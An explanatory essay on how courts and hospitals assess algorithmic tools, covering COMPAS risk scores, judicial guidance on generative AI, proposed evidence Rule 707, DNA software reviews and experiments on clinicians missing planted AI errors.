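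People still disagree about which rate should be equal across groups. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that unequal false positive rates are poor evidence of bias, because they can appear even when a judge treats people with the same risk alike. To equalise them, a court might have to detain people in one group at a lower risk than people in another. Others reply that a law-abiding person in the group with the higher base rate is still more likely to be wrongly flagged. How much that matters depends on the consequences, since a false flag that leads to an offer of drug treatment does much less harm than one that leads to jail.

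The base rates may also be misleading, since COMPAS was tested against new charges and not all crimes lead to charges. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffends, but the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one and 70% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 45% and 35%. The tool would then rate the more heavily policed group as more dangerous, and a test against police records would seem to confirm that rating.

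Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. The overall rate of reoffending should have been about 36%, not 45%, so flags were right less often than either side had said. Correcting the error hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its complaint.

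### What to ask about a score

A judge should first find out what event the score predicts and over what period. A new shoplifting charge within two years is very different from an assault. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime were later charged with one.

The judge also needs to know what share of people with the same score reoffended. COMPAS scores are ranks within a comparison group, so an 8 means the person scored higher than about 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. If few people in the group reoffend, even someone who scores 10 may have a fairly low risk. A statement such as "Of 100 people with this score in this state, 45 faced a new charge within two years" is far more useful to a judge than "high risk".

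That figure has to come from a reasonably recent local validation study, with separate results for each main group of defendants. The court can ask the agency that supplies the scores for this study. If no such study exists, the judge has no good reason to think that a score means the same thing in Wisconsin as in Florida.

Even an accurate score may add little to what the judge already knows. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS predicted correctly for about 65% of people in the Broward data. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was at least as accurate, so a court could often use an interpretable model instead. A judge who reads the criminal record and then consults a score based largely on that record may count the same convictions twice.

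Finally, the judge should let the defendant see every input and correct any mistakes, then ask for the score to be recalculated. Rodríguez would have learned from a recalculation how much the wrong answer mattered, without seeing the formula.

### Judges who use generative AI

Judges also use language models for the writing and research behind their rulings. The judiciary of England and Wales published *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* in December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025. It allows judges to use a chatbot to summarise a long text, if they check the summary, or to help with emails and presentations. It advises against using one for legal analysis, or for research that the judge can't verify independently. Under the guidance, judges should not type anything that isn't already public into a public chatbot. They should also watch for invented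 cases in the parties' submissions, and for hidden text that a person can't see but a computer can read, which could influence an AI summary of the document.

English judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, but they don't normally have to disclose that they used AI to prepare it. Expert witnesses may face a stricter standard. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has told experts to be open about using AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. The difference makes some sense, because to cross-examine an expert, lawyers need to know how the expert reached an opinion, whereas a judge publishes reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. But if an AI summary left out an important document, the published reasons may not show it.

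American federal courts have looser rules. The Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated interim guidance in July 2025 that lets judges and their staff use AI and encourages each court to write its own policy. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases to AI, and anyone who uses AI should independently verify its output.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed a flawed opinion on an intern's use of generative AI, then banned his staff from using it for research and drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges* (2026) reports that other federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida,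 used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

Judges can check some AI results more easily than others. A clerk can compare each date in an AI-generated procedural history with the court's own records. An answer to a legal question during a hearing is harder to check, because the judge would have to open each cited case, confirm that it supports the point and look for later decisions that changed the law. A judge without time to do that can adjourn or ask both lawyers to respond to the answer. Courts also have to teach judges these checks. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, Michele Neitz of San Francisco Law School argues that courts do litigants a disservice when they introduce AI without training judges to detect bias and avoid invented answers.

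### The reliability test for expert evidence

When a party wants to use AI output as evidence, the judge decides whether the court may hear it. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party that offers an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact.
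- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Much of what a judge should check comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. Federal courts had previously asked mainly whether a method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves. It suggested that they consider whether the method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether it is generally accepted.

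Several of these factors resemble the checks in a hospital audit. For example, an error rate measured on clear photographs is weak evidence of how well a face-recognition program works on a dark, blurred image from a petrol station. A judge who applies Rule 702 properly will therefore want tests on images like the one in the case.

### What source code can show about DNA software

Courts have had more practice with DNA software than with most other opaque systems. A swab from a gun handle often contains DNA from several people, some of it scarce or damaged. If an analyst can't separate the profiles, a laboratory may use probabilistic genotyping, which is software that calculates how well different combinations of people would explain the measurements. It reports its result as a likelihood ratio:

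LR = probability of the data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

A likelihood ratio of one million means that the DNA data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not, which is different from a one-in-a-million chance that he did not contribute. Suppose that, before the DNA result, the suspect was no more likely to be the source than any of two million other people. The result would raise the odds that he was the source from 1:2,000,000 to 1:2, a probability of about one third. A judge can prevent this common misunderstanding without knowing anything about the software.

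The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court considered access to such software in *State v. Pickett* (2021). After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a handgun and a ski mask. Analysts couldn't interpret the mixed DNA on them with the usual methods, but TrueAllele, a program from Cybergenetics, linked it to Corey Pickett. His lawyers asked to examine the source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms, including a $1 million penalty for a leak. It argued that validation studies had established the program's reliability, and that reading its roughly 170,000 lines of code would take years. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

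The appeal court reversed that decision. It held that if the state relies on novel software of this kind, the defence may examine the source code and related records, including test results, bug reports and change logs, under a suitable protective order. Many of the validation studies involved people who worked for the developer, and the judges knew that examinations of other DNA programs had revealed faults.

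One of those programs was the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner used in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, the defence could not get an expert review. When a federal court allowed one in 2016, the expert found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the DNA data. Matthews and colleagues measured the function's effects in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019). Of the 439 samples from the city's own validation study, 104 triggered the function, and it skewed the results towards linking people to samples that contained none of their DNA.

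Validation can easily miss such a fault, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a sample. Testers can mix the DNA of known people and check that the program gives high ratios to contributors and low ones to non-contributors. But if it gives a contributor a ratio of one million, the testers can't tell whether it should have been 10,000. Someone who reads the code can see whether the program performs the calculation its developers describe, what it does with unusual samples, and what they changed after the last validation.

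Reviewing source code can't replace validation, because an untidy program may give good results and a perfectly coded one may implement a bad theory. Source code is also much less informative for a neural network, because it mostly describes how to train and run the network, while the learned rules are in the weights. A defendant in a case involving a neural network would gain more from the training data, the test results and permission to run the network on new examples.

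### Where validation runs out

A validation study supports a result only for the kinds of sample it included. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the published studies of probabilistic genotyping and considered the method reliable for mixtures of up to three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Developers and laboratories have since published tests on more complex mixtures, but crime-scene samples can be more damaged than those laboratories mix for a study.

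Two good programs can also disagree about one sample. In a murder case in Potsdam, New York, STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele, supported a link between the defendant, Oral Hillary, and DNA from under the victim's fingernails. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and Hillary was later acquitted. Laboratories need local validation for much the same reason that hospitals do, because their equipment and procedures differ and affect the measurements that the software receives.

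### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert witness relies on AI, but it is less clear what happens when a party offers the output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program but has no idea how it works. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules. In 2025, the committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would apply to the same evidence given as a witness's opinion. The first version exempted "simple scientific instruments".

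The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Furman reports that three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

Many critics disliked the term "machine-generated". Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that it could literally cover any computer printout. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the foundation also feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. This worry is reasonable, since a rule for admitting AI output without an expert could seem to encourage leaving experts out. Others wanted standards written for machines rather than borrowed from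 a rule about human experts.

Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the Department of Justice's view that proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports adoption on the grounds that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

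Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee in May that such evidence was already turning up in her colleagues' cases. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone from one that analyses them to infer relationships between people. A copy may need no expert, but an analyst who drew such an inference would have to defend it in court. Andrea Roth, a law professor, added that a judge can currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. The Department of Justice's lawyer had argued earlier that judges can already demand an expert under their general powers. Even if they can, a discretionary power gives a defendant much less protection than a rule judges have to follow.

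On 7 May 2026, the committee looked at three revised versions and preferred the middle one. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The rule would not apply to facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

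The draft comes with a note on what judges would usually consider:

- whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
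- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works, including what a human expert would have to disclose

Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is a compromise between those who demand explanations and those who, like London, accept a good record of tested accuracy. It suits a courtroom, where the opponent can't cross-examine a program. The committee also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

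The committee did not recommend that draft for publication and planned to discuss the rule with technical experts and lawyers at its next meeting. On 3–4 June, the Standing Committee, which supervises the rule-drafting committees, decided not to act on the proposal and sent it back, Proskauer reports. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

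Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the planned autumn conference as a chance to decide whether the rule was needed at all, along with a draft rule on deepfakes (fabricated recordings and images). *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with deepfakes. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Under the draft deepfake rule, a party would need some evidence of fabrication to challenge a recording. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered such a challenge, though the survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned.

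The conference does not appear to have saved Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Under the existing rules, a judge can still ask the questions in the draft note.

### What a judge can assess without help

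A judge can check a lot without technical training. The documents should show what the system was designed for, which version produced the output, and whether the validation studies tested that version. The judge can also compare the cases in those studies with the one in court. If a face-recognition program was tested on passport photographs and the evidence is a blurred image taken from above, the judge can ask for a better test or exclude the result. A judge can also easily see whether the testers worked for the developer and whether the other side had a fair chance to examine the system.

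Judges need help when the answer depends on the quality of the tests or the code. They can't be expected to notice that a study used too few samples, or that a change to one function affects the results for DNA mixtures from four people. Often the parties' own experts can explain this. A neutral expert is most useful when those experts contradict each other on a technical point that decides the issue, or when only one side can afford an expert. In criminal cases, an expert paid to help the defence may be even more valuable, because someone has to look for faults that the prosecution has no reason to find.

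Federal Rule 706 lets judges appoint their own experts. The expert must tell both parties the findings, and either party can cross-examine the expert. In criminal cases the fee comes from public funds, and in most civil cases the judge divides it between the parties. A risk score at an ordinary sentencing hearing would rarely justify the expense, but a court system could commission one expert study of the tool that produces the scores and share it with all its judges.

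An appointed expert may not settle the matter. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, prosecutors in Michigan used STRmix to link a man to a pistol. The DNA came from three people, and the man's supposed share was 7%, well below the 20% in the President's Council's review. The software calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge appointed two experts, who disagreed about whether the result was reliable enough, and she excluded it. In 2021, a federal appeals court reversed her decision, finding that the software had been tested, had passed peer review, had a low error rate and was widely accepted.

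Most of those grounds concern the software in general, but the experts disagreed largely about samples as small as this one. A judge will learn more by asking an expert a narrow question, such as how often this version has wrongly linked people to three-person mixtures when their supposed share was below 10%. If nobody has tested this, the judge can rule on the evidence knowing that it falls outside the range anyone has checked.

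## How reliably do experts catch an AI system's errors?

In experiments, doctors have missed many of the mistakes that researchers planted in an AI system's outputs, and bad AI advice has often made them less accurate than they were without it. Yet hospitals often accept an imperfect system because they expect a doctor to review its outputs and correct the mistakes.

### Experiments with faulty advice

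In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older.

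Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray. For a biased model, it might highlight low bone density, which is common in old people but isn't a sign of pneumonia. Clinicians who saw these maps lost 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' answers (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*, 2026). The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

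*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead, citing an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

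Commentators give different results for this trial, both correct, because the researchers used two measures. Bihorac reports scores of 73.3% for the physicians with faulty advice and 84.9% for the others. These scores cover a physician's whole reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Ashoo reports how often the physician's first choice of diagnosis was right, which was in 76% of cases for the physicians with faulty advice and 90% for the others.

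Both measures average all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points, twice the average gap. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

Ashoo reports that in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, junior clinicians in simulated consultations caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. More senior doctors might catch more, but an earlier experiment with mammograms showed that experience gives only partial protection.

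*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
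|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. But in a 2026 study, Taib and colleagues had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases both with and without AI, while a camera tracked their eyes. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods with AI.

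The same readers coped well when the AI marked something harmless, and their specificity remained good (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A reader can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no hint of where to look in an unmarked image.

Doctors also reject good advice. Sánchez cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found that people tended to override algorithms even after learning they were more accurate, and that this tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. A warning that makes doctors distrust everything the system produces could therefore do as much harm as good.

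### Why experts miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. The machine may therefore not be the main cause of the bias. Doctors may simply find it hard to ignore a confident second opinion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

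Lack of time may be another cause, but the evidence is mixed. The physicians in Qazi's study had more than 12 minutes per case and still made mistakes. In 2024, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour. Wrong advice from an AI system led them to abandon an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

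Language models pose a particular problem because they describe a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones didn't improve it significantly. A doctor's confidence isn't a reliable warning either. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes a test of software that helps diagnose autism. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the software's accuracy.

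Serious errors can also be too rare to keep a reader alert. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, which found that 1.47% contained invented information and that 44% of these inventions could have affected a patient's care. A doctor would therefore read about 155 sentences for each serious invention. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

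Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reports that 15 surgeons who graded AI summaries of hospital stays agreed only moderately, and the estimates of their agreement were very uncertain. In *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System*, three lung specialists rated AI answers, and their agreement score for accuracy was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If one doctor overrules a system and another would have accepted its answer, the first hasn't necessarily caught an error.

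Finally, doctors who rely on AI may lose some of the skill they need to check it. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics had introduced software that points out polyps during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. But three months is a short time to lose a skill. The drop could also reflect differences between the patients in the two periods, or doctors paying less attention when they knew the software was off.

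### When is checking cheaper than doing the work?

A doctor could guard against all these problems by working out every answer independently, but then the system would save no time. Ashoo asks why a doctor would use AI at all if checking a recommendation means reading the studies, weighing the evidence and reaching a conclusion.

How reliably a doctor catches an AI system's errors depends on the kind of error the doctor is looking for. Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to read a patient's record and 5 to write a summary. If an AI system drafts the summary, the doctor spends an average of one minute correcting it. Checking only the draft's statements against the record takes another 4 minutes, so the job takes 5 minutes instead of 20. But to find out whether the draft omits something important, the doctor has to read the full record and spend perhaps 2 minutes comparing it with the draft.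 With corrections, the job then takes 18 minutes, which saves only 2.

Checking is easy when the output points to something specific, such as a marked polyp that an endoscopist can look at in a few seconds. It is also easy when the reviewer already knows the facts, like a doctor who has just seen the patient. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI has helped in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but not in Goh's trial, where checking a diagnosis took much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it.

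Checking an AI system's output takes a lot of work when the output is a claim that nothing is wrong, because the reviewer must look everywhere. Reviewers can't check some outputs at all at the time they're needed. For example, a judge who reads a risk score at sentencing can't tell whether the defendant will reoffend.

Studies measuring how much work it takes to review AI output have given mixed results. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages, which used 146,000 real conversations. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or wrong details for doctors to remove. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sarah Preum's warning that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor".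 Adapting the drafts to each doctor's writing style improved their accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

Researchers at New York University instead found a small time saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing them might cancel out. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

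One way to limit the work of checking is to check most carefully where a mistake would do the most harm. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose a brief check for reversible, low-risk tasks such as formatting a note. A physician would have to reason independently about riskier outputs, and a second person would review decisions such as a disputed chemotherapy dose. The paper offers no evidence that this works, but it is better than asking busy staff to review everything with the same care, which they are unlikely to do.

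### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 of these policies. One of his two objections is that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. In earlier experiments by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, for example, members of the public who used risk scores to make predictions couldn't reliably judge the accuracy of the scores or of their own predictions.

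His second objection is that such policies make faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor then escape responsibility, while that person takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. The Loomis decision fits this description well. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to see a secret score, partly because they would also consider other information, but gave them no way to tell when the score was wrong.

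Green instead wants institutions to justify algorithms before adopting them. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and a democratic process would approve or reject it.

Other scholars see more value in human oversight. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be involved in an automated decision for reasons other than catching errors. A loan officer can listen to an applicant and treat them with respect, or slow down a process that would otherwise go too fast. The three scholars think lawmakers should state which role they want the person to play and design the system so that the person can play it. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight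 can be effective if the overseer has the power to intervene, enough information about the situation, self-control and the right intentions.

There is also evidence that reviewers catch many errors in some tasks. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors are probably easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because the reviewer can compare the text with what the doctor said.

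Green's objections are strong against a rule that only requires someone to be present. As Sánchez observes, a doctor can satisfy such a rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Green doesn't claim that human review is useless, and his objections don't show that it is. His demand for evidence is compatible with both replies, since each describes something an institution could test before relying on a human reviewer.

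### What helps reviewers?

The best evidence so far supports showing doctors how likely each answer is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its suggestions contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a green, amber or red light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

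The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the rating together, so it isn't clear which one helped. Other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all of them learned the same mistake from similar training data, they would approve a wrong answer, and the doctor would have less reason than before to question it.

Many people recommend that doctors form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, but the results have been disappointing. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians worked on written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI system became steadily less reliable. Recording their own opinion first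 did not make them more accurate overall.

Everett's trial also showed that doctors can sway the AI. When the model had seen a physician's three possible diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a diagnosis without showing it to the AI. The hospital can later use this record of what the doctor would have done alone to see whether the AI helped.

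Evidence on explanations is mixed. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports more success with heat maps than Jabbour had. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. When the AI advice was deliberately discordant, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time without heat maps and about 17% with them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* says less experienced readers benefited more. Breast radiologists may be better than general hospital staff at judging whether a highlighted area matters, but six people are too few to settle the question.

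Training alone isn't enough, because all of Qazi's physicians had received it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training prevented some mistakes, although Ashoo says it made no difference. The best training may be practice at reasoning. Bihorac cites a study of Chinese medical students in which one AI tutor asked them to explain their thinking and another gave answers on request. A week after the researchers removed the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with questions alone solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. These results are only suggestive, because the students were tested on just one case.

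A natural remedy is to add a second reader, as many breast-screening programmes already do with radiologists. But if each reader catches 16% of false statements, as the junior clinicians did, two working independently would catch only about 29%. They would catch even fewer if both believed the same fluent but false sentences. A second reader is more useful where each reader already catches most errors, and should work without seeing the first reader's conclusion.

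Hospitals could also plant test errors among real outputs and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped volunteers find targets later when they were rare. Nobody seems to have run a trial of this with doctors who review AI outputs. A hospital that planted errors would need to make sure none could reach a patient.

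If readers handle false alarms better than missed cases, the developer or hospital can also adjust the system to miss fewer cases. *Automation bias in action* (Taib et al., 2026) recommends taking this into account when choosing the cut-off. However, more prompts take readers more time. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

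### Everyday use and formal audits

These experiments show that experts can be misled, but not how often it happens in ordinary work. Researchers planted errors in 30% or 50% of the suggestions, far more than a good system would make, which might make doctors more suspicious than usual. Doctors might also be less careful in a written exercise, where no patient can come to harm. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, the researchers couldn't distinguish notes by doctors who had AI-prepared information from notes by doctors who didn't. That is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors noticed mistakes.

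An auditor can avoid some of the problems that affect a doctor on a ward, because the auditor has more time and can include as many rare or difficult cases as the test needs. Automation bias is still a danger if the experts who decide the correct answers have already seen the system's output, so they should label each case before they see it.

Plausible wording and disagreement between experts cause almost the same problems in audits as they do elsewhere. An auditor may miss the same false statements in a well-written summary as any other reader, which is another reason to write the scoring criteria in advance. Several experts should grade the answers separately, and the audit should report how often they disagreed. If the experts use the system every day, the auditor should also consider whether those experts can still do the task well without it.

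An audit also has to test the people who will use the system, because seeing its output can make them worse at catching its errors. Suppose a hospital relies on doctors to find the fractures that its detector misses. If doctors find these at the same rates as the cancers in Taib's study, they will catch 71 of every 100 on their own but only 39 after seeing that the detector flagged nothing. To measure this effect, the auditor can give doctors the same cases with and without the system, several weeks apart, and include some that the system gets wrong.

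After launch, some hospitals may want to count how often doctors overrule the system. Sánchez proposes studying this figure but warns that it is hard to interpret. A very low rate may mean that doctors are accepting everything the system produces, or that the system is very accurate. The hospital can tell which only by checking a sample of cases where the doctor and the system agreed.

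## Who should carry out the audit and decide whether to deploy?

An auditor needs to understand the work the system will do, have access to the system and to suitable cases, and have no reason to want a good result. Someone also needs the authority to reject the system. Five candidates could do some of this, but each lacks something important.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Cost |
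|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional | Knows the cases, but often not the statistics | Usually one output at a time | No stake in the sale, but may like a product that saves time | Many hours, repeated by every user |
| Committee of the deploying organisation | Can combine clinical or legal, technical and statistical skills | Local cases, and whatever the contract allows | Separate from the developer, but not from managers who want the product | Staff time for every product, which is hard for a small institution |
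| Developer | Knows the model best and the local setting least | Everything except local cases | Has a product to sell | Shared among all customers |
| Outside auditor | Knows the methods, but has to learn the setting | Depends on the contract | Good, unless the developer chooses and pays the auditor | Fees, which several buyers can share |
| Regulator | Has specialists, but many products to review | Can demand confidential documents | No stake in the sale, but open to political pressure | Paid by taxpayers or through developers' fees |

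Individual professionals are the least suited to audit a system and decide whether to deploy it. Suppose an audit requires a doctor to read 300 cases at five minutes each, or 25 hours. If a hospital's 40 emergency doctors each did this, they would spend 1,000 hours in total and might reach different verdicts on the same product. Their time is better spent on checks that only they can make, such as whether the patient in front of them falls within the approved use. Judges have less choice when they rule on evidence, because the law gives them that decision.

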